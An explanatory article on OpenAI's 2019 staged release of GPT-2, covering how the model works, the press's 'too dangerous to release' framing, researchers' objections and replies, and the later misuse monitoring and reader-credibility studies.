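# GPT-2's staged release and the "too dangerous to release" claim

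## GPT-2 and the custom of publishing AI models

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that generates text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, an AI research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, citing possible misuse. It then released larger versions in steps, ending with the full model in November 2019.

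AI researchers normally put models like GPT-2 online for anyone to download. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research. Shevlane knew of no earlier attempt to reduce risks by changing how the field shares its work. Whether it made sense to hold GPT-2 back depends on what the model could do and on what other people lose when a laboratory keeps a model to itself.

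### How GPT-2 works

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Given the words "She poured milk into her", a good model gives a high probability to "tea" and a very low one to "tractor". Strictly speaking, GPT-2 works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

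P(s₁, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the first token and sₙ is the last. To write text, the program picks one of the more likely next tokens, adds it to the passage and repeats.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a large set of connected arithmetic units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Engineers also call these numbers parameters and describe a model's size by how many it has. During training, the network predicts the next token in real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the correct token a higher probability. After many adjustments, the weights hold what the network has learned about grammar, style and facts. Anyone who has the file of weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

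Nobody has to label the training text, because the next word in any document serves as the answer. This allowed OpenAI to use a very large body of writing. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2 by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports that they collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. They kept pages whose links had earned at least three "karma" points from other users, a rough sign of quality. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had slightly over 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes of text.

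*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing GPT-2, gives the full model's size as 1.5 billion parameters. That was more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT, had, and the training data had grown by a similar factor. The design had changed little, so OpenAI had few secret methods to protect. It mainly withheld the full model's trained parameters, which had taken a large amount of computation to produce, along with the data set and the training code.

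Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, corrected the parameter counts of the smaller ones. The scores below come from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage when people need a long stretch of the preceding text to guess it.

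| Version | Size as first reported | Layers in the network | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 12 | 46.0% |
| 355M | 345M | 24 | 55.5% |
| 774M | 762M | 36 | 60.1% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 48 | 63.2% |

The best earlier system had scored 59.2% on LAMBADA, and people score above 95%. Each increase in model size improved the score by less than the one before. The last increase, to the full model that was withheld, roughly doubled the parameter count and added about three points. LAMBADA does not measure how convincing a fake news article is, so these figures don't show how much extra risk the full model carried.

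### What it could and could not do

The best-known sample in OpenAI's post began with a prompt about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report. It named the herd, gave the unicorns four horns, and introduced a biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who finds a valley with a natural fountain.

OpenAI staff had picked the published samples by hand, as they acknowledged in a footnote, and usually needed a few tries to get a good one. The model produced reasonable text about 50% of the time on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on highly technical or obscure ones. OpenAI also listed typical faults: repetition, sudden changes of topic, and errors about how the world works, such as fires burning under water.

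Radford and colleagues then tried the model on tasks it had not been trained for, which researchers call zero-shot testing. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article. To get a translation, they gave the model several pairs of English and French sentences, then a new English sentence without its French translation. The results varied widely by task.

- On questions about a document in front of it, GPT-2 scored 55 on a scale where people score 89. That equalled or beat three of four comparison systems whose developers had trained them on more than 127,000 worked examples. Some of its success came from crude habits, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document.
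- On factual questions without a document, it got 4.1% right. Systems that could look up documents managed 30 to 50%.
- Its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and they confused details such as how many cars were in a crash.
- From French into English it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. From English into French it scored 5. The surprise was that it could translate at all, since the researchers had tried to filter out pages in other languages and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.

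Radford and colleagues concluded that, for practical purposes, this zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able". OpenAI's judgement that the model was too risky to publish concerned different uses. A fake product review or an abusive post can serve its purpose without being accurate, whereas a summary that gets the number of cars wrong is a bad summary. People could also adapt the model for misuse by training it further, which is known as fine-tuning. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then ask it for a review with a given star rating. The case for caution rested on the model's ability to produce fluent text cheaply and in quantity, which the benchmarks did little to measure.

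### Why researchers publish code and weights

When AI researchers publish a paper, their colleagues expect them to put the code on a public site such as GitHub, and often the trained model as well. Shevlane compares the code to a biologist's laboratory notebook. The code lets others repeat the experiment and check that the model performs as the paper claims. But retraining a large model can take many weeks and thousands of dollars or more, so most researchers have no practical way to check such a model without its weights.

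Published weights also give other people a starting point. Solaiman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a finished model often takes far less data and computing power than building one from nothing. They had seen GPT-2 put to uses including grammar correction, code completion, poetry and chatbots. The saving matters most to groups with little money. Company laboratories train a disproportionate share of the largest models, because few university groups can pay for the computing or the engineering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, adds that speakers of languages with few written texts may be able to adapt an openly published model that has learned mostly from other languages.

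Following the custom also helps researchers' careers. Papers at the main conferences bring status and jobs, and reviewers tend to favor papers that link to their code. But some data stays private. Google and Facebook, for example, have in-house data sets that their researchers use without sharing.

The custom made no particular provision for risk to the public. An author can demand a citation but has no say over what others do with published work, and no one can recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them. OpenAI's licence for the small GPT-2 asked people to use the model "responsibly" without defining the word, and Shevlane was not aware of any attempt to enforce it. A member of OpenAI's policy team told him that such licences are not enforceable in practice around the world. In early 2019, a laboratory that wanted control over how its model was used had to decide before publication,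 because it would have almost no control afterwards.

### OpenAI's thinking before GPT-2

OpenAI began as a non-profit that aimed to build artificial general intelligence and make sure that it benefits everyone. It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI committed to providing public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its research. But it also wrote that it expected to publish less in future because of "safety and security concerns", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was making this argument publicly at the time.

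*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published two months earlier, explains the reasoning behind that sentence at greater length. It examines how criminals, terrorists and governments might exploit AI within about five years. Three of its 26 authors were at OpenAI. Much of its argument concerns cost. Spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker writes a message tailored to one victim, takes skilled labour, so attackers reserve it for valuable targets. If software did the research and writing, more people could afford to do it, and against many more victims. The report also predicts that automated propaganda and disinformation will grow.

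Brundage and colleagues saw openness as part of the problem, because other researchers could reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks, and papers often came with the code. They suggested that the field study several alternatives. A laboratory might assess the risks of certain work before publishing it, or share the work only with organisations that met security and ethical standards. It might also offer what they called central access, in which customers use a model as a service without receiving its technical details. People in the field now usually call this structured access. Brundage and colleagues doubted that limits on the spread of code would fully succeed, because some researchers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted.

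They also wrote that concerns about misuse should not become an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy, and that anyone who restricted publication should explain why in public.

Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei helped write both the report and, a year later, the GPT-2 announcement, which had seven authors. They had a position on publication before they had a model to apply it to, which counts against the idea that OpenAI invented the misuse concern to promote GPT-2. This also means that some of the people judging the model's risks had been looking for a chance to try a new approach.

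### Four questions for judging the decision

The GPT-2 decision had more than one purpose, so it could succeed at one and fail at another. The same four questions apply to later decisions to withhold a model.

1. Did withholding the model prevent or delay harm? It could do so only if someone wanted to misuse the full version for something that the smaller versions and other tools could not do, and only until somebody else built an equivalent. Researchers call this replication: building a model of similar size and ability from the published description. The dates of successful replications therefore put a limit on the counterfactual delay, meaning how much later the capability became public because of the decision. Records of misuse before and after each release are the other main evidence, and they are weaker than they look. Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums, and said plainly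 that governments and sophisticated criminal groups are hard to observe. If no misuse comes to light, the model may have been harmless, the delay may have worked, or the misuse may have happened out of sight. It also matters what people did with the time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes OpenAI's aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, so finished studies and working detection tools count in the decision's favour. Useful work that people could not do in the meantime counts against it.

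2. Did it change how others release models? A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing", a way to start changing habits before the stakes became high. On this count the decision could succeed even if GPT-2 itself was harmless. The best evidence would be a laboratory that held back a model it would otherwise have published, and whose staff named GPT-2 as a reason. A closed model proves little without such a statement, because companies also keep weights private to make money. Favourable mentions in later writing need some care as well. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release as a recognised method with GPT-2 as an example, but its author, Irene Solaiman, was also the first author of OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release.

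3. Did it produce publicity, and for whose benefit? In a look back at 2019, a writer at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw a deliberate effort to create hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the decision. Shevlane offers a reason why the suspicion is hard to avoid. To call a model dangerous is also to call it new and powerful, so a laboratory cannot warn about its own work without seeming to claim credit for it. OpenAI did have something to gain from attention. By OpenAI's own account, its leaders and Elon Musk had decided in late 2017 that the next step was to create a for-profit entity, and the GPT-2 announcement included a recruitment notice. A motive of this kind does not show that the concern was insincere. Internal discussions from before the announcement would be better evidence, as would the way OpenAI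 briefed journalists and any later gains in money or recruits. Benefits to outsiders belong in the account too, if the attention brought funding or interest to research on detecting machine-written text.

4. Did it make later warnings less believable? Psychologists speak of a false-alarm effect when people respond less to warnings from a source whose earlier warnings did not come true. The strongest evidence would be a study that measured belief in a new warning among people who knew the GPT-2 story and people who did not. Critics who bring up GPT-2 when they dismiss a later warning are weaker evidence, since someone who already distrusts AI companies will reach for whatever example is handy. The answer also depends on what the warning was. OpenAI wrote in February 2019 that it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. A missing disaster does not refute a statement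 like that in the way it would refute a firm prediction, but members of the public who heard only that a company had built something too dangerous to release may well have taken it as a firm prediction.

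## The February 2019 announcement and how it was reported

The description of GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release" came from headlines, though people often remember it as OpenAI's own. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019 does not contain that phrase, or even the word "dangerous". The phrase made OpenAI look more certain than it was.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the full model because people might use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples of misuse were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. These were predictions, since no version of GPT-2 was public yet. OpenAI also listed good uses, such as writing assistants and better speech recognition.

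OpenAI argued that programs could already fake images, audio and video cheaply, and that GPT-2 was a sign convincing text would soon be cheap to produce too. It thought the public would have to become more sceptical of what they read online. It asked governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI, and suggested in a footnote that politicians consider penalties for misuse.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had "the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results". It hoped only to limit the number of organisations that could do so at first, and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. It called the release "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and wrote about withholding the model, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

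In computer security, responsible disclosure means that someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the people who can fix it, and publishes the details only after they have had time to do so. The comparison with GPT-2 is imperfect, because nobody can issue a patch that stops readers from believing fake text. The nearest equivalents are detection tools and a warier public, and both depend on people knowing that the technology exists. OpenAI therefore had a reason to publicise the risk while withholding the model, a combination that many of its critics objected to.

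### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The Guardian's headline on 14 February was that the new text generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Wired's headline the same day omitted the "may be" and called GPT-2 the text generator "that's too dangerous to make public". OpenAI had set an embargo for selected journalists, so several similar stories appeared together, and there is little point in crediting one outlet with the idea. Slate, which people sometimes name as the source, published its article later that month.

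Other outlets soon dropped the qualification in the Guardian's headline. On 15 February, Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, wrote in the Independent that the software "is too dangerous to make public, its creators say". The article quoted OpenAI's announcement several times, but none of the quotations supports that sentence. It also left out OpenAI's doubts about the decision and its admission that others could rebuild the model. TechCrunch's version of 17 February, which Bailey listed in *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous*, did not specify who considered the generator too dangerous. The World Economic Forum's website carried a piece by Robitzski (2019), *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous*, which again attributed the judgement to the researchers.

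By November 2019, the press was attributing the phrase to OpenAI. When the company published the full model that month, The Verge's headline called it the AI "it said was too dangerous to share", as reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*. In April 2026, Hacker News user surprisetalk (2026) reposted Slate's old article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*.

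CNN's *This AI is so good at writing* accurately summarized the decision in its first sentence, saying that the researchers would not release the system "for fear of how it could be misused". The headlines were less accurate, but they can be defended as shorthand, since OpenAI did hold the model back because it feared misuse and a headline has no room to explain doubts.

OpenAI was unsure whether GPT-2 was dangerous, but the headlines presented it as a finding that the model was. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, a critical account of the episode, reports that OpenAI later said it was not completely sure the model was safe, and had not meant journalists to think it knew the model to be dangerous. The company said its concerns were more about text generators in general.

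### What OpenAI staff told reporters

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made the most alarming statements, and they were mainly about the future. In *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (Vincent, 2019), he said that someone would eventually use synthetic media "to break an information state". By this he meant filling the internet with so much coherent nonsense that people could no longer have real conversations. He added that language models were less mature than deepfakes (realistic fake videos), but close enough to justify caution.

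In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Clark said that the technology could serve disinformation or propaganda if it matured, "and I'd give it one or two years". He also said, "We're trying to get ahead of this." His remarks are easier to read as a warning about the next few years of research than as a claim that GPT-2 would do great damage the day it went online.

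David Luan, the vice-president of engineering, was more excited. He described a GPT-2 essay arguing that recycling is bad for the world, and said it would have earned a good score on the SAT, an American college admissions test. He told Vincent that the next step was to give the model more data, and that OpenAI was interested to see what would happen, "and maybe a little scared".

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, played the results down. He said that an essay as good as the one on recycling "only happens a small fraction of the time". He also called GPT-2 "nowhere near as good as specialized translation systems", though he thought it was "crazy" that it could translate at all. Vincent quoted nothing from him about danger or the decision to withhold the model.

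Later accounts give Amodei a larger role. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* (2026) says that OpenAI declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release and that Amodei "insisted that the world needed time to prepare". The part about time has some basis, because he helped write the announcement, in which OpenAI said it wanted to give researchers more time for discussion. He shares responsibility for the announcement's reasoning, but the phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from the headlines and is not a quotation from him.

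### Who got to try the model

OpenAI briefed the journalists by email under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, as is normal for such announcements. About half of the email concerned GPT-2, and the other half concerned the ethics of releasing AI models in general. The Next Web complained that these were separate stories and that sending them together encouraged journalists to write that GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

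Some publications also received temporary access to the model, including The Verge and MIT Technology Review. Vincent reported that GPT-2 responded to an antisemitic prompt with more antisemitism and attributed a made-up book to Joseph Goebbels. MIT Technology Review typed half a sentence about Russia declaring war on the United States and received a news story with invented quotations from both governments. It also found that the program often produced either "superficially coherent gibberish" or text that seemed to come straight from news sites.

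A handful of prompts can show that a model is capable of something, but not how often it fails or how it compares with other systems. Researchers could have measured this with access to the large model, but most had only the technical paper, the small model and several hundred unedited samples from the large one. Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, complained on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, although journalists had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. Researchers commented in the articles, but neither Vincent nor MIT Technology Review reported that these researchers had tried the model.

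OpenAI showed drafts of the announcement to some outsiders, which let them criticise the policy but not test the model. OpenAI began sharing the larger versions with research partners in May, three months after journalists had used one.

The order in which OpenAI shared the news hurt its plan to have AI researchers develop new publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom. Most of those researchers learned of the experiment at the same time as the general public, through stories that many of them thought were exaggerated. Clark told critics on Twitter that the idea was to have this conversation and find better approaches. The Next Web concluded that researchers ended up arguing about the media coverage instead.

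### The objections

Researchers in natural language processing reacted mostly negatively. A common complaint was that GPT-2 was nothing new. Packt Hub, a technology news site, collected some early responses, including a tweet by Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia. She pointed to "active research from other groups" and accused OpenAI of promoting its model "like it has never been done before". She also said OpenAI was spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce its work.

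How new the model looked depended on which test people chose. Researchers often compare language models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a passage of n tokens, it is:

Perplexity = P(s₁, …, sₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48, compared with the previous record of 18.3. One researcher joked that this improvement of 0.8 had apparently made the model dangerous. On LAMBADA, a test that requires a long stretch of context, GPT-2 lowered perplexity from 99 to 8.6. People score between about 1 and 2 on that test.

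The LAMBADA result is more relevant to the dispute, because a fake article has to stay on its subject for several paragraphs. Anandkumar was still right that other laboratories were working along the same lines, so an equivalent model would probably appear soon. This is a good reason to expect a short delay, but it does not show that the model was harmless.

Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, criticized the decision on different grounds, calling it "a win-win-win for OpenAI". He wrote that the work was good, and that withholding it made it seem better while preventing others from replicating it. It also let OpenAI "talk about saving the world by ramping up the fear of AI". His point about replication is serious because the argument for caution depended on the full model being much more convincing than the small one. Outsiders had to trust OpenAI on that or pay to build their own version.

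Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University and a former OpenAI intern, thought in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that this criticism went too far. He noted that OpenAI had released code and hundreds of raw samples, which he considered up to the standard of other papers in the field. He still wanted to know whether OpenAI could have given researchers limited access to the model.

Other critics doubted that machine-written text would change much. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that "you don't need AI to create fake news" because people can easily do it. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies.

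The most direct request for release was Hugh Zhang's open letter *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Zhang compared text generators with Photoshop. People had learned to doubt photographs because everyone knew that anyone could edit them, and a widely available text generator might teach them to doubt text in the same way. On this view, keeping the model private would delay the skepticism that protects people.

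A weakness of the comparison is that most people rely on text far more than on photographs for what they know about the world. A short comment also contains few signs of who wrote it, so people who learn that any comment may be fake still won't know which ones to ignore.

### The replies

The Gradient also published a reply to Zhang, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, by Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student. He argued that the main danger was astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. His example was the mass of fake comments in favour of ending net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Those comments were recognisable as fake because they followed almost the same format. A text generator could write thousands of comments that all differed, and its trouble with long passages would hardly matter for such short texts.

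This is also a good answer to Socher and LeCun. People can write fake comments, but someone has to pay them for their time. Lowe made the same point about governments that employ thousands of propagandists. A text generator would let those governments do more, and would let groups with less money run similar campaigns.

Zelikman expected somebody to put an equivalent model online within a few months. He supported withholding the model anyway, because he wanted the field to practise on a case where mistakes would do little harm. He also wanted lawmakers to notice, and titled one section of his article "Legislation Needs Hype". For legitimate research, he suggested giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract.

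Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai who had helped develop the methods behind such models, told Vincent that the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would be impossible to filter. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) rejected the claim that GPT-2 did not deserve media attention. He agreed that the algorithm was not a real leap, but argued that people outside the field had not taken earlier warnings, including his own, seriously until OpenAI showed them what a model could do.

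He then estimated what it would cost to build another one:

- OpenAI's previous model had taken eight GPUs, the chips that researchers use to train neural networks, about a month. GPT-2 had roughly ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 GPUs for a month.
- Ten rented servers with eight GPUs each would cost about $5,300 apiece for the month, or around $50,000 in total. Trial and error might double that.
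- Someone with more patience could buy eight GPUs and a machine to hold them for about $20,000, and train the model over ten months.

Howard concluded that withholding the model would probably give people at least a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. But it would also keep the model from small organisations that could not spend $100,000, a sum easily afforded by the attacker he feared most, a foreign government trying to influence an election. He thought the only practical defence was to let many people use the same tools to find and answer disinformation, which withholding the model made harder. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release it.

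Howard and Zelikman agreed on most of the facts. Both expected someone to rebuild the model, and both knew that rich attackers could do it themselves. They disagreed about which attackers mattered most. Withholding the model would do little to stop governments and would leave defenders worse equipped, but it would protect the public from people who could download a finished model and could never train one, until someone else published an equivalent. Nobody in February 2019 had good evidence about how many attackers belonged to each group.

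### Was it a marketing exercise?

In August 2019, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* said that the announcement had "catapulted" OpenAI into the public eye. But OpenAI could have benefited from this attention without having withheld the model to get it.

Lowe took the suspicion seriously. He wrote that OpenAI had clearly sought press coverage, or it would not have given journalists access. Publicity also tends to bring a non-profit donations. He said outsiders could not know whether influence and money were the main motive. He was inclined to believe OpenAI because he knew some of its staff, but that gives people who don't know them little reason to believe it.

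The hand-picked samples are weak evidence of deception. OpenAI admitted that it had selected them and stated how many attempts each had needed. The unicorn story took ten, according to Cockburn. Lowe had rarely seen other papers report this number, and had not reported it in his own. The recruitment line does not prove much either. It was one sentence at the end of the post, in which OpenAI asked for people interested in policy implications as well as in building models.

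OpenAI's stated doubts count somewhat in its favour, because a company that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to write that it might be making the wrong decision. But stating them did OpenAI little harm, since few readers of the news coverage ever saw them. Neither Vincent nor MIT Technology Review quoted the sentence in which OpenAI said it was unsure.

OpenAI also thanked eleven people for comments on drafts. They included Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford, and Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University. Others were insiders, such as OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and John Schulman. OpenAI sought outside advice before it published, but the list doesn't show whether the advisers agreed with the decision. One of them, the law professor Ryan Calo, later told CNN that the decision made sense to him, according to Stanford CIS's extract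 from *This AI is so good at writing*. His opinion is a little less independent because he had commented on drafts.

The best evidence about motive comes from a 2020 interview in which the senior staff member who called the decision partly "a symbolic thing" described what happened inside OpenAI before the announcement. During 2018, people at OpenAI experimented with early versions of GPT-2, and he asked others whether "deep fakes for text" were a concern. Some told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around December or January, he sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results to colleagues and told them which had worked on the first attempt, and they became more worried.

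He also said he had been concerned about Google. On 29 January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related model, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. He expected Google to say little about the risks, and recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this." OpenAI wanted to speak first and influence how people would talk about machine-written text.

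If he remembers correctly, the worry about misuse arose months before there was an announcement to promote. OpenAI also wanted publicity, but at least partly for the warning itself. He said the staff had expected an unpleasant reaction, which does not fit well with a plan to impress other researchers. However, he was describing his own decision more than a year later and had an obvious interest in presenting it well.

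Critics often point to what OpenAI did next. On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after the announcement, it introduced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited profit. On 22 July, Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment. A hostile essay from Arrowsmith Press asks what had happened to "charity and the public good" and claims that OpenAI told the press GPT-2 was "too dangerous to make public", but that phrase comes from Wired's headline.

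The timing gives OpenAI a plausible financial motive, since a company about to look for investors benefits from appearing to have powerful technology. But its leaders had decided in late 2017 to create a for-profit entity, so the reaction to GPT-2 cannot have given them the idea. The dates also do not show that Microsoft invested because of the announcement. If OpenAI had withheld the model to have something exclusive to sell, it gave up that exclusivity in November, less than four months after Microsoft's investment, by letting anyone download the full version for free.

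## What nine months of staged release found about misuse

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019. Between the steps, it watched online forums for signs of misuse, and outside researchers studied the larger versions. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But its research partners had found that many readers believed news stories written with GPT-2, and that extremists could train the model to produce propaganda.

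### The timetable

| Month in 2019 | Version | Share of the full model's size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 8% | The technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355M | 23% | Sample texts from all four versions, about 250,000 for each version and setting, and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774M | 50% | The first edition of the report by Solaiman and colleagues, and a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse |
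| November | 1.5B | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and an updated report |

Synced (2019) dates the last step to 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

In February, OpenAI decided to withhold the model, gave no end date, and did not say that larger versions would follow. It first used the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the original post, and defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The pauses were meant to let people examine each version and see what happened after its release. In November the company wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", but the public record of that plan begins in May.

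The May update also listed what OpenAI had considered before releasing the 355M version:

- how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much of the work people would still have to do themselves
- how likely other groups were to replicate GPT-2 and publish the result, and how soon
- evidence of how people were using the public version, and experts' inferences about uses that OpenAI could not see
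- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as OpenAI's own generator of product reviews
- demand for the models for beneficial purposes
- advice from experts and other interested people.

OpenAI said it was still uncertain about some of these factors. It did not explain how it had weighed them against each other, or what result would have made it stop. It judged the 355M version riskier than the 124M version but much less risky than the full model. It also believed that many groups could already train something as capable as the 355M version, a reason that would have applied however dangerous the model was.

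In the August post that released the 774M version, OpenAI said early research on how convincing readers found GPT-2's stories had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". MIT Technology Review reported the reasons in favor of release: OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use, and people were using the smaller models for code completion, grammar help and question-answering systems for medical assistance. OpenAI expected to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version could change the plan. This was the closest it came to naming conditions for stopping, and it did not say how serious the misuse would have to be.

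By November, other organisations had released larger language models. OpenAI said it had continued with its schedule anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The final months of waiting were therefore partly a demonstration, and could have protected the public only to the extent that GPT-2 offered something those larger models did not.

### The research partnerships

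OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions of GPT-2 with selected researchers in May, and by August it had named four partner institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies' Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias in the model's text. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detection programs still work after someone fine-tunes the model on specialised material.

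Solaiman and colleagues describe the arrangement as the result of long negotiations. Partners received the model itself, access through a secure interface, or both. The legal agreement allowed them to use the model only for approved research and barred them from selling anything based on it or passing it on. They had to report regularly to OpenAI and send it their manuscripts for a safety review before submitting them for publication. OpenAI published a general version of the agreement as a template for other laboratories.

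These partnerships partly addressed the February complaint that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims about the full model, since four institutions now could. But OpenAI chose the institutions and approved what they would study, so the check was narrower than a public model would have allowed. The work was also slow. OpenAI's post on the final release described results from Cornell and Middlebury, but none from Oregon or Texas.

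### What readers believed

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, the founder of Politiwatch, ran the experiments on readers. They used a New York Times article from May 2019 in which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protested against the American seizure of a cargo ship. They gave GPT-2 the opening of the article and had it write the rest. They recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person read either the real article or one of GPT-2's versions and rated its credibility on a four-point scale.

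The first round, in July 2019, used the 355M model, which anyone could already download. Kreps and McCain described it in a Foreign Affairs article that Majalla republished as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They generated 20 stories, picked the three most convincing and showed them, along with the original article, to about 500 people. Between 58% and 72% of readers found the GPT-2 stories credible, depending on the story, compared with 83% for the real article. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, as did about the same proportion of those who read the least credible GPT-2 story.

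The methods *Appendix* (2020) explains how the researchers chose the stories. They screened for errors of grammar or fact, and for text that wandered off the subject. One rejected story moved from Kim Jong Un to a long passage about Easter cake. But some mistakes survived the selection. One of the three stories described DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as "the initials of North Korean leader Kim Jong Un’s father". Another called a congressman the chairman of a committee that does not exist. Most readers still found these stories credible.

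Kreps and McCain repeated the survey with the larger models. Solaiman and colleagues report that, averaged over the selected stories, readers found the 355M model's text credible about 66% of the time. The 774M and 1.5B models both scored about 75%, which was statistically similar to the real Times article. One story from the 774M model scored higher than the Times article.

These percentages measure what a person can do with GPT-2, because someone first read the output and discarded most of it. They also partly reflect the Times's own writing. Every story began with one or two real sentences by a Times journalist, and readers may have carried their trust in that opening over to the rest. The researchers thought this setup fairly imitated a disinformation campaign, in which a person would write the false claim at the top and have GPT-2 fill in the details.

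The comparison between model sizes was also slightly uneven. All of the 355M model's stories continued from two sentences of the original, while some of the larger models' stories continued from only one, which gave the smaller model a little more help.

In October 2019, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, and a short program cleaned them up. The program deleted lines about newsletters and subscriptions, everything after the model's end-of-text marker, and any unfinished last sentence. It did not reject any stories. For each model, about 200 people each read a different, randomly chosen story and answered questions about whether it was believable, accurate and clear. The researchers combined the answers into a score out of 10.

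| Version | Hand-picked stories rated credible | Score of unselected stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774M | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | about 75% | 6.91 |

They also used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the whole spread of scores for each pair of models. The test compares the share of each model's stories that fell at or below a given score, and finds the score at which those shares differ most. Between the 774M and 1.5B models, the largest difference was only about 5 percentage points. If the two models were equally credible, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 96% of the time. Both differed clearly from the 355M model.

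### What the shrinking gap means

Going from 355M to 774M parameters raised the credibility score by 0.65 points, and doubling the size again, to the full model, added 0.19. The version OpenAI released in August was almost as useful for mass-producing fake news stories as the full model, which it held back until November. OpenAI came to the same conclusion and said the small increase in credibility made it more inclined to publish the full model.

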